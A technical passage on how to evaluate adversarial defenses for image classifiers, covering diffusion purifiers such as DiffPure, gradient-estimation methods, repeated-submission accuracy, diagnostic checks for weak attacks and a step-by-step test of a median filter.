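DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model trains by predicting the random noise in noisy photographs. To purify an image $x$, the filter first adds noise up to a chosen step $T$:

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

It then removes the noise in many small steps:

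$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\eta_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z.$$

Here $\eta_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $z$ is fresh noise scaled by $\sigma_t$, $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains after one noising step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. A generator starts from pure noise at step 1,000. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise only up to step 100, so the image keeps its main shapes.

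With the usual settings, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90. Relative to the image, the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 43 of the 255 brightness steps, more than five times the largest change an attacker can make at 8/255. But a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction. The denoising network therefore has to remove most of the perturbation.

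Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *ADBM*. DiffPure assumes that clean and attacked images become nearly indistinguishable once the filter has added its noise, and they argue that this assumption often fails. In their tests, going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

GDMP, another purifier from 2022, steers each denoising step towards the input image so that the result keeps more of its content.

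### Four ways to get a gradient

DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can run PGD through it, but memory limits the attack. Computing the gradient with the chain rule requires the intermediate results of every layer in every call to the network, so a hundred calls take about a hundred times the memory of one. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that a method that stores all of these results could not reach 30 steps on their graphics card with 16 small images at a time.

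Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. Leaving out the noise, it treats denoising as a differential equation $dx/dt=h(x,t)$ and finds the gradient $a(t)=\partial L/\partial x(t)$ by solving a second equation in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}a.$$

Instead of storing $x(t)$, the computer reconstructs it while computing the gradient. The gradient would be exact with a perfect solver, but real solvers take steps of finite size, so the reconstructed images drift away from those the filter produced. The resulting gradient is therefore wrong for the filter's actual images.

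BPDA takes even less compute because it skips the purifier in the backward pass, usually replacing it with the identity function. The identity approximates this kind of filter poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers respond to clean images and found that blurring and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make strong, structured changes.

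*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise as the full filter in fewer, larger steps. The attacker differentiates through this shorter process, which fits in memory, and then tests the resulting adversarial input on the full filter.

The remaining method gives the exact gradient by trading time for memory. Kang and colleagues run the filter once and keep only the images $x'_t$ between denoising steps, which take little space. They then work backwards, recomputing one step $f_r$ at a time:

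$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}}=\left(\frac{\partial f_r(x'_{t+1})}{\partial x'_{t+1}}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}.$$

The attack discards the intermediate results of each step after running it, so memory use stays almost constant even for 1,000 steps. The extra computation is roughly one more run of the filter.

### The successive tests of DiffPure

Lee and Kim isolated the effect of the gradient by attacking DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with PGD and EOT, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. GDMP's accuracy fell further, from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06% with the surrogate.

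With the same gradient, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. The rebuilt random transformations of BaRT had produced the same reversal, probably for the same reason.

Their test of SODEF, a purifier that does not use diffusion, shows how a poor gradient can reverse a conclusion. Without SODEF, the underlying classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, accuracy was about four points higher (57.76%) when the attack used the adjoint method, but about four points lower (49.28%) when it used the full gradient.

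Kang and colleagues combined exact gradients with an additional loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same step, so that the early part of the chain receives a direct signal. DiffPure's accuracy fell from the original 71.29% to 45.31%, and on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, from 40.93% to 28.13%.

Li and colleagues got almost the same CIFAR-10 result without the additional loss. They noted that Lee and Kim's surrogate was not a full gradient, and that an earlier exact-gradient test by Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023) had used too few steps or draws. Their own test used 200 steps, 20 draws and exact gradients. The following results are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier, a WideResNet-70-16, at 8/255:

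| Test | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original | Adjoint | 71.29% |
| Li and colleagues | BPDA | 81.40% |
| Huanran Chen and colleagues | Exact, fewer steps or draws | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | Exact, additional loss | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |

Accuracy under attack was 45.64% after doubling the draws to 40 and 46.16% after doubling the steps to 400, so this particular attack had levelled off. The test covered 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about two points, so the last two rows are indistinguishable.

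### When the random draws disagree

Averaging gradients over random draws works well if one perturbation can fool the filter on most of them. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that diffusion purifiers often violate this condition. If half the draws require one change to the image and half require another, the average gradient may produce neither.

Their attack estimates how likely each draw is to yield to a shared perturbation and uses that probability $q_i$ to weight its gradient. It also saves time by sending the combined gradient back through a single representative purification:

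$$\sum_i q_i J_i^\top\nabla_{u_i}L\;\approx\;\hat J^\top\sum_i q_i\nabla_{u_i}L.$$

Here $u_i$ is the output of the $i$-th purification, $J_i$ is its matrix of derivatives, and $\hat J$ is the matrix for the representative purification. With ten draws, this approximation takes roughly a tenth of the time. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.54%, averaged over ten purifications of each image, compared with 52.73% under PGD with up to 150 steps in three runs. The full weighted gradient lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, to about 39%. Replacing $\hat J$ with the identity raised accuracy by 27 points.

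Two methods from the transfer attacks on HGD also beat plain PGD here. Randomly changing the input reduced accuracy to 45.64%, and smoothing the gradient reduced it to 45.04%. This makes sense because, as with BaRT, a perturbation has to transfer between the defense's random draws.

### One submission or ten

So far, accuracy has meant the chance of a correct answer on one submission. An attacker who can send the same image again gets a new draw each time. If the filter errs on an attacked image with probability $p$, the chance of at least one error in $n$ independent submissions is

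$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an adversarial image has a probability $p=0.3$ of being misclassified after each independent purification, an attacker who submits it ten times has a $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who purifies it only once has a 70% chance of recording it as robust.

Wang and colleagues purified each image ten times and reported the average accuracy as well as the share of images that the system got right all ten times. These are their results at 8/255 with the WideResNet-70-16:

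| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten right | GDMP, average | GDMP, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

A tester has to measure the share of images that survive ten submissions directly, because the average accuracy does not determine it. If every attacked image had the same 42.54% chance of being classified correctly, only 0.02% would survive all ten. If each image were either always classified correctly or always misclassified, 42.54% would survive. The measured share, 22.66%, lies between the two because some images are much more likely than others to be classified correctly.

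Requiring DiffPure to classify each image correctly ten times in a row lowers its accuracy on clean images from 90.98% to 76.56%, so part of the loss does not come from the attack. A fair measure of the attack's effect compares the 22.66% accuracy under attack with 76.56%, not 90.98%.

Whether ten submissions is the right number to test depends on the application. Wang and colleagues give the example of a login, where one success is enough and the attack takes little effort to repeat. If the system locks the account after a few attempts, that limit determines $n$. Spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can keep trying indefinitely. A single submission is the better measure if the attacker has only one chance, or if a person will review the first rejected attempt. The defender could also derive the random numbers from the image, so that resubmitting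 the same image always gives the same answer, but an attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly.

Voting is a more useful countermeasure. Suppose the system purifies each image ten times and errs only if at least six results agree on a wrong class. With $p=0.3$, the chance of an error is at most 4.7% on one submission and at most 38% over ten. But if $p$ is above one half, voting may make an error more likely. Voting also requires ten times as much computation from the defender, whether or not anyone is attacking.

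### Faulty gradients and the latest figures

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined earlier code meant to compute exact gradients and found that much of it did not. Recomputing a denoising step gives the right gradient only if the second run matches the first, and in some code rounding probably changed the diffusion times at which the network ran. In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the input also affects every denoising step through the guidance, but earlier code left that path out of the gradient.

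MimicDiffusion builds the purified image entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance. Differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient. The reported accuracy under that attack, 92.67% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, was close to what one would expect without an attack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured an accuracy of 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

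Their results for DiffPure are less dramatic under the ordinary count. With one purification of the final image, they measured 48.05% after ten attack steps. They present this as an improvement on the 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, but Li and colleagues had already reached 45.83% with a longer attack. Their result for GDMP was 19.53%, below Lee and Kim's 24.06%. The 41.64% that Wang and colleagues measured for GDMP is therefore a poor guide to its real robustness.

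With repeated purification, DiffPure's accuracy on the WideResNet-70-16 fell to 17.19% and GDMP's to 7.03%. This test purified each image ten times at every one of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, so an image could get up to 1,000 chances to fail. If a perturbation had no effect and each random purification had a 0.3% chance of causing an error, ten chances would produce an error 3% of the time and 1,000 chances 95% of the time. A real attacker may see an error on their own computer, but the defender will purify the image again with a different random draw. The test therefore overstates how often ten submissions of the finished image would produce an error.

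Another of their tests avoids most of this problem by finishing the attack first and then purifying the resulting image 20 times. A WideResNet-28-10 classified 30.86% of images correctly all 20 times with DiffPure and 10.55% with GDMP. The attack ran for only 20 steps, so a longer one might lower both figures.

Under a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy and GDMP 16.80%. Voting leaves DiffPure about as accurate as it is on a single submission under the best attacks, but the attacker loses much of the benefit of trying again. The test also compared attack methods using the same corrected gradients. DiffHammer's weighting lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 1.17 points, or three images out of 256, and did worse than the ordinary attack on GDMP. *DiffAttack*'s additional loss made no difference on DiffPure and did worse on ImageNet. Both refinements may therefore have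 been compensating for poor gradients.

Kassis and colleagues explain the results with a theorem that an attack through the purifier effectively makes the diffusion model produce adversarial images. The attacker changes only the image, although the paper describes the attack as optimising the model's weights. The theorem restates the fact that the loss depends on the image through the purifier. It explains why skipping the purifier in the backward pass loses information, but it can't be used to predict how far accuracy will fall.

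### An attack outside the budget

The lowest accuracies in *DiffBreak* come from a different attack, which learns a separate smoothing kernel for each pixel. It produces broad changes that random noise and denoising do not easily remove, much like the smoothed perturbations that bypassed HGD. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting.

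This attack keeps the LPIPS distance, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network's features, below 0.05, and sets no L∞ or L2 limit. As with feature squeezing, the result is therefore not evidence against a claim of robustness within an L∞ limit of 8/255. But it counts against the broader hope that a model of clean images will remove any change too small for people to notice, which was the main attraction of purification.

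*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack and also found 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that denoises in one step. Two purifiers that instead optimise the image, one of them the paper's own, kept substantially more accuracy. The test used 64 images and three trials. Perturbations computed on DiffPure did not transfer well to the new method, but a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the project has attacked the new method directly.

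### What now stands

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, the lowest accuracy under attack in these tests is about 39% for a single submission and 38% for a vote over ten purifications. Estimates for repeated submission range from 10% to 23%, depending on the attack and the number of submissions. All of these figures are upper estimates. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 70.72% accuracy under attack without a purifier.

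Purification looks better when the attacker uses a norm that the adversarially trained network did not train on. That network trained only on L∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 8.48% against L1 changes (the sum of all absolute changes) of up to 12 and 28.98% against L2 changes of up to 1, while DiffPure with five denoising steps reached 44.3% and 60.8%. The comparison is rough because the tests used AutoAttack on the trained network and PGD with EOT on the purifier, but the gaps are large.

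Combining DiffPure with adversarial training lowered accuracy in a test by Wang and colleagues. The adversarially trained network kept 60.0% accuracy alone. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy fell to about 52%, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly all ten times they were submitted.

Papers from 2026 still use tests of very different strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows the protocol of 200 steps, 20 draws and exact gradients, and warns that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average of 66.23% over three norms using BPDA. BPDA overstated DiffPure's robustness by 36 points, though it may suit PurSAMERE's different purifier better. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure substantially restores accuracy under AutoAttack, in an oblivious test that does not differentiate through the purifier. Adaptive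 attacks had beaten DiffPure three years earlier.

### Does an expensive attack count as protection?

An attack with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for one image. A defender could reasonably argue that few attackers will do this much computation. Researchers have made similar arguments about randomised filters, especially when the attacker has to work in real time.

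DiffPure also appears to work well against weaker attackers. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues tested it at 8/255 with three query attacks and one transfer attack. It averaged 92.20% accuracy, compared with 93.93% on clean images and 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network under the same attacks. These attackers lack information rather than computing power. The transfer attack used an undefended classifier as its surrogate, but an attacker could download a diffusion model like the one in DiffPure, put it in front of the surrogate, and use exact gradients.

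Athalye and colleagues rejected limits on an attacker's computing power, and Li and colleagues also argue that an attack is worth running even if it takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' best evidence comes from running the filter with fewer steps. With a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, DiffPure kept 41.21% accuracy under attack when it used 100 steps and 41.41% when it used one. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. Using 100 steps instead of one made the attack take a hundred times as much computation without making the system more robust.

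Adding denoising steps increases the attacker's and the defender's computation in the same proportion, because each attack purifies an image 4,000 times however many steps the filter takes. But the defender has to purify every image that arrives, while the attacker only has to process the few worth attacking. Attacks also need less computation as methods improve. DiffHammer reached 90% of the best result on DiffPure in about 20 attack steps with ten draws each, or 20,000 runs of the denoising network if the filter takes 100 denoising steps.

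Cost can still matter for a particular system, and its owner can estimate what an attack would cost and what the attacker would gain. Reports of robust accuracy should include this estimate and its date, because what a computing budget allows changes from year to year, unlike a perturbation budget of 8/255.

In practice, the amount of computation may hinder testers more than attackers. An attacker can use all of their computing time on one image, but a tester needs hundreds of images, and the tests above used between 64 and 512. *NADD* (2026) still uses approximate gradients where full ones are impractical to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers exact gradients with memory that does not grow with the number of purification steps, which removes one reason for running a weak test. The attack still takes a lot of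 computing time, so purifiers that need only one or a few denoising steps are much easier to test properly.

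## Checks that show whether a test attack was too weak

A tester can recognise some weak attacks from their results alone, because the results contain patterns that a working attack could not produce. But nobody could have predicted DiffPure's later accuracy figures from its first test.

### Five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that can indicate obfuscated gradients. These are gradients that are missing or wrong, change at random, or vanish or explode in a very long computation.

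It is a warning sign if a single-step attack beats an iterative one. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. FGSM also beat iterative attacks in the original tests of feature squeezing, SHIELD and total variance minimisation, but the more likely cause there was that the attacks ignored the filter, so the extra steps only fitted the perturbation more closely to the classifier without the filter.

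A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack. PGD through the Hyperprior codec failed this check badly.

If the attacker can change an image by any amount, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. An attack that still fails on some images is not working. The oblivious L∞ attack on the four-pixel filter would not pass this check, because it fails at every ε.

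Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget $\varepsilon$. If sampling succeeds where the gradient attack failed, that is strong evidence of misleading gradients, but if it finds nothing, that is very little evidence that the gradient attack was strong enough. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights that all have the same size $m$, a step along the gradient's signs shifts the score by $3072\,\varepsilon m$. Random signs typically shift it by $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon m$, or about $55\,\varepsilon m$, and the best of 100,000 random draws reaches about 4.4 times that, or 8% of the gradient's shift.

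The last sign that an attack was too weak is that its success rate does not rise with a larger budget. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible attack cannot succeed less often when the budget grows. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026), FGSM was tested on MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones and cameras. It caused errors on 98.8% of 500 images at ε = 0.01, but on 97.6% of the same images at ε = 0.05. The larger attack therefore failed on at least six images where the smaller one had succeeded. FGSM always moves the full distance allowed, so it can overshoot.

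All five signs come from comparing one attack with another, so a consistently mediocre attack may show none of them. The oblivious L2 attack on the four-pixel filter does no worse with more steps, and it succeeds more often as the budget grows, until it always succeeds. Yet it needs five times the budget of an attack through the filter. Random sampling would reveal this weakness on a four-pixel input, but probably not on one with thousands of pixels.

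### Later diagnostic tools

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues expanded checks of this kind into a longer checklist, which also includes running several types of attack, some of which do not use gradients. But a tester can complete the whole list with badly designed attacks. In 2020, after breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues advised testers to design attacks that target the whole system, stay simple, and use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. This is good advice, but testers have to judge how to apply it to each defence, and they have no score for deciding when an attack is good enough.

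Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, took a more mechanical approach and examined the attack run itself. They defined six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

- the gradient is missing or zero;
- the system's answer changes when the tester repeats the same input;
- the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that the system classifies correctly;
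- the loss was still improving when the attack stopped;
- the attack fooled the substitute it was computed on but not the real system;
- the attack failed even without a budget.

Software can check all six automatically. But an attack that converges smoothly to a poor solution, and succeeds at large budgets, triggers none of them.

The binarisation test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, the tester samples random points around it, some well inside the budget and some at its edge. The tester then replaces the defended network's final layer with one trained to classify the inner and outer points differently, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network has an adversarial example within the budget,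 and a sound attack should find one. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it.

Failing the binarisation test is much more informative than passing it. A weak attack may pass because the planted example is easier to reach than the real ones. The test also replaces the final layer, so it can't detect a fault that involves the original one. The next case involves such a fault.

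### When a fixed suite aims at the wrong outcome

AutoAttack has fixed settings and a fixed success criterion, which is that some other class must outscore the correct one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for which this is the wrong goal. The defence is a training method, not an input filter. It gives each of the $K$ real classes a dummy partner, so the network outputs $2K$ scores. The network is trained to classify attacked images of class $y$ as the dummy class $y+K$, which the system then maps back to $y$.

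Suppose the correct class has a score of 5, its dummy partner 3 and the best wrong class 2. An attack looks for the easiest way to overtake the correct class, which training has made the dummy class. It changes the scores to 3, 5 and 2. By AutoAttack's measure the attack has won by 2 points, but the system translates the dummy back and gives the right answer. For a real error, a wrong class has to beat both scores:

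$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i > \max(z_y,\ z_{y+K}).$$

In the example, the wrong class still trails by 3.

The new attack pushes down both scores at once. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\tilde z$ is the list of scores divided by the gap between the two highest. The weight α shifts the effort towards whichever of the two safe classes is ahead, and $c$ sets how sharply it does so. Yu and colleagues tested three versions of the defence, each built on a different form of adversarial training. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

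| Training method, with dummy classes | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack ran for 4,900 steps on the PGD-AT model, but the new attack beat its result within three, because extra steps do not help an attack that optimizes the wrong objective.

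A tester could partly repair AutoAttack by giving it only $K$ scores, the larger of each pair. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output is not enough, and their experiments give some support. The attack worked less well when they made the switch between the two safe scores abrupt instead of gradual, so that the attack pushed down only one score at a time.

Filters can create the same mismatch between an attack's goal and what counts as an error. An attack on feature squeezing has to cause an error without being rejected, and a single error against a random filter may be luck. Before using a fixed suite, a tester should write down what counts as an error for the finished system and check that the suite's attacks are designed to cause that error.

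### Counting the worst case for each image

Different attacks often fail on different images, so reporting the accuracy under each attack separately can hide how vulnerable a system is. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy on 100 images. The first fools the system on images 1 to 40 and the second on images 41 to 80. The system withstands both attacks on only 20 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%, and a third attack of the same strength could reduce it to zero. If the first two attacks had fooled the system on the same 40 images, the limit would be 60%, and if their successes were unrelated, it would be about 36%.

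The figure to report is therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \big[f(g(a(x_i)))=y_i\big],$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Carlini and colleagues recommend this count, and AutoAttack uses it for its four components. The worst-attack figures from the 2017 competition did not, so a per-image count could only have given the same accuracy or less.

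The same count should include restarts. In *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study on MNIST, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran PGD from five random starts at ε = 0.15 and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. This narrow range shows that average accuracy hardly depends on the starting point, but the attack may not have found every vulnerable image, because each run might have missed a different set.

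When a filter is random, the minimum accuracy across attacks also counts errors that happened by chance. To correct for this, a tester can choose the most damaging attack for each image using one set of random draws, then measure accuracy on that attacked image with fresh draws.

### Twelve filters against two versions of one attack

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest recent comparison of oblivious and adaptive attacks on simple filters. In the system it studies, a small network on a device classifies an image itself if the gap between its two highest probabilities, used as a measure of confidence, is at least 0.72. Otherwise it sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. The attacker tries to shrink the gap so that too many images go to the cloud, which overloads the servers and makes other users wait. The attack doesn't need to cause a wrong label.

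Gu and colleagues put twelve filter settings in front of the small network:

- JPEG at qualities 90, 75 and 50;
- colour depth of 7, 6 and 5 bits;
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255;
- a 3-by-3 median filter;
- random resizing and padding;
- reduced colour depth followed by a median filter.

The tests used 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with ε = 8/255 and 40 PGD steps. The adaptive version of the attack averaged eight random draws per step for the random filters and used BPDA with the identity function for the other filters.

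Without an attack, the system sent 46.3% of the images to the cloud, so a filter that stopped the attack completely would bring the figure down to about 46%. With the attack and no filter, the system sent 99.9%. JPEG at quality 50 did best against the oblivious attack, but 85.6% of images still went to the cloud. With random resizing, or with reduced colour depth and a median filter, the figure was 91–93%. Under the adaptive attack, it was at least 99.8% for every setting and reached 100% for six of them. Repeating the adaptive attack with two other random seeds changed the results by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

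At this budget, none of the filters gave useful protection against an attacker who knew the filter was there. On clean images, the filters also lowered the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

However, the experiment can't show which filter is best, or whether any of them forces the attacker to make larger changes. In a separate test without filters, the attack already sent at least 99.9% of images to the cloud at ε = 0.5/255. The filter test used sixteen times that budget, so a filter that forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, like the averaging filter on four pixels, would still have looked useless. Running the adaptive attack at 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255 would have been more informative.

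Lowering confidence is also easier than making a wrong class win, so the 99.8% does not measure how often the same attack would have changed the label behind each filter. In the main test without filters, the attack reduced the small network's accuracy from 73.1% to 28.8% as a side effect of lowering confidence.

Gu and colleagues ran several of the checks described above, though on the unfiltered system. They swept the budget, compared PGD with random noise of the same size, and varied the number of steps. At 2/255, one step sent 82.8% of images to the cloud and five steps sent 99.8%. They also tried up to 30 random sign patterns per image at 8/255. Of the images that the small network normally classifies itself, this sent 78.6% to the cloud, compared with 99.8% for PGD. Random search can therefore do well against a system with good gradients, and is a warning sign only if it succeeds where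 the gradient attack fails.

### How other papers from 2026 report filters

Mukta and colleagues tested six types of filter on three networks, using only FGSM and assuming an attacker unaware of the filter. They acknowledge these limits and call their figures upper bounds. With the best filter at ε = 0.001, ResNet-50 classified 52.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 26.0% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0, both compact networks.

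They argue that using a weak attack makes their conclusion safer, since a filter that fails against FGSM would also fail against anything stronger. This is right for the filters that failed, but it doesn't support the 52.2% result, which a stronger attack might reduce to zero. Their guide for practitioners still recommends 4-bit colour for networks like ResNet-50 based on that result.

The EfficientNetB0 result has a different problem. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely two images match, was 4.56 decibels at every ε. This corresponds to a typical difference of 59% of the full brightness range, when ε should have allowed only a tiny fraction of that. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their image-quality comparison, but they keep the network in their security results. If the attacked images reached the network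 on the wrong scale, that would explain why no filter helped and why changing ε made no difference. Gu and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by checking that their saved images stayed within the budget.

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. At ε = 16/255, their untargeted attack moved the click off the intended button or field in 75.1% of cases on one model and 72.9% on the other. JPEG compression or blurring cut this to between 13.1% and 20.9%. They label the test "non-adaptive" and leave adaptive defences to future work, but they also conclude that fixed preprocessing substantially suppresses the attack. Their results support that conclusion only for an attack that ignores the filter. Given the JPEG results in *GateDrain*, there is little reason to expect the same protection against an attacker who includes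 the filter in the attack.

Hummel and colleagues were more cautious about their own filter, which rounds each pixel of an MNIST digit to one of 16 levels. They applied it to images that PGD had generated against the classifier without the filter at ε = 0.15, and accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. They say this result does not justify a claim of robustness.

Most of that gain probably comes from the choice of ε. The 16 levels are 1/15, or 0.067, apart. If the filter rounds to the nearest level, a black pixel that the attack has raised to 0.15 becomes 0.133, and a white pixel lowered to 0.85 becomes 0.867, so the filter in effect reduces ε from 0.15 to 0.133. Without the filter, PGD left 75.14% accuracy at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives 46.7% at 0.133, almost exactly the accuracy with the filter. At ε = 0.17, rounding would instead increase the change to 0.20, so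 the filter would probably lower accuracy. A sweep over closely spaced values of ε could reveal this effect, which a test at a single value can't.

### Can software write the adaptive attack?

Adaptive tests take expert time, which is one reason papers leave them out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could do the work by giving them the code of published defences and asking for attacks. The models did well on simplified, exercise-like defences but broke only a small share of those in real research code. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so those results are a poor guide to what they can do now. It is still unclear how much expert time they now save in adaptive testing.

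Automatic attacks are worth trying because success is easy to verify. The tester only has to check that the images are within the perturbation budget and run them through the system. If the software finds no attack, the tester learns as little as from any other failed attempt.

### Testing a median filter

A 3-by-3 median filter in front of a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier is a good case for a complete test because the filter is simple and deterministic.

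1. **Write down the claim.** For example: the system keeps at least 40% accuracy against any untargeted change of up to 8/255 in L∞, made by an attacker who knows the filter and the classifier. Choose 1,000 test images in advance. With that many, the sampling error on a figure near 50% is about three points either way.

2. **Take the exact gradient.** The filter replaces each value with the middle one of nine. Its derivative is 1 for the input pixel that supplied the middle value and 0 for the other eight. If a pixel is not the middle value in any window, its gradient is zero and a sign step leaves it where it is. It may start to matter later, when its neighbours have moved. Flat areas contain many equal values, and a random start breaks the ties. To catch programming errors, change a few pixels very slightly and compare the change in the loss with the gradient's prediction.

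3. **Raise the number of steps until accuracy levels off.** Run PGD through the filter with 100 steps, then 200, 400 and so on, until doubling the number changes the result on fewer than about five of the 1,000 images. Small steps matter here, because the gradient changes whenever a different pixel becomes the middle one. Try two or three step sizes, and both the cross-entropy and the lead of the best wrong class as the loss.

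4. **Restart from ten random points.** Record which images fail in each run. If the tenth run still finds several new failures, keep going.

5. **Try attacks that do not depend on this gradient.** Run PGD on the bare classifier and on a separately trained classifier with its own median filter, and test the resulting images on the real system. Run BPDA with the identity as well, and a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack on the whole system. Compare the results image by image. The average may favour the white-box attack even if a transferred one breaks 20 images that it missed, and those 20 show that the white-box attack needs more work.

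6. **Sweep the budget.** Use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 out of 255, and scale the step size with the budget so that the attack can reach its edge. Accuracy should never rise. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image flat grey, which the median filter leaves unchanged, so even this crude attack leaves only about 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. PGD should do better still, and if it leaves more than 10%, something is wrong with it.

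7. **Count the worst case for each image.** Save every attacked image with 8-bit values, check that it is still within the budget, and run it through the system again. An image counts as robust only if no attack from any of these runs succeeded on it, including those at smaller budgets.

An evaluation should also run the same attacks on the classifier without the filter, and report worst-case and clean accuracy both with and without it. Each worst-case accuracy is an upper estimate, but the difference between the two can be too high or too low. It overstates what the filter adds if the attacks came closer to the true worst case on the unfiltered classifier than on the filtered one.
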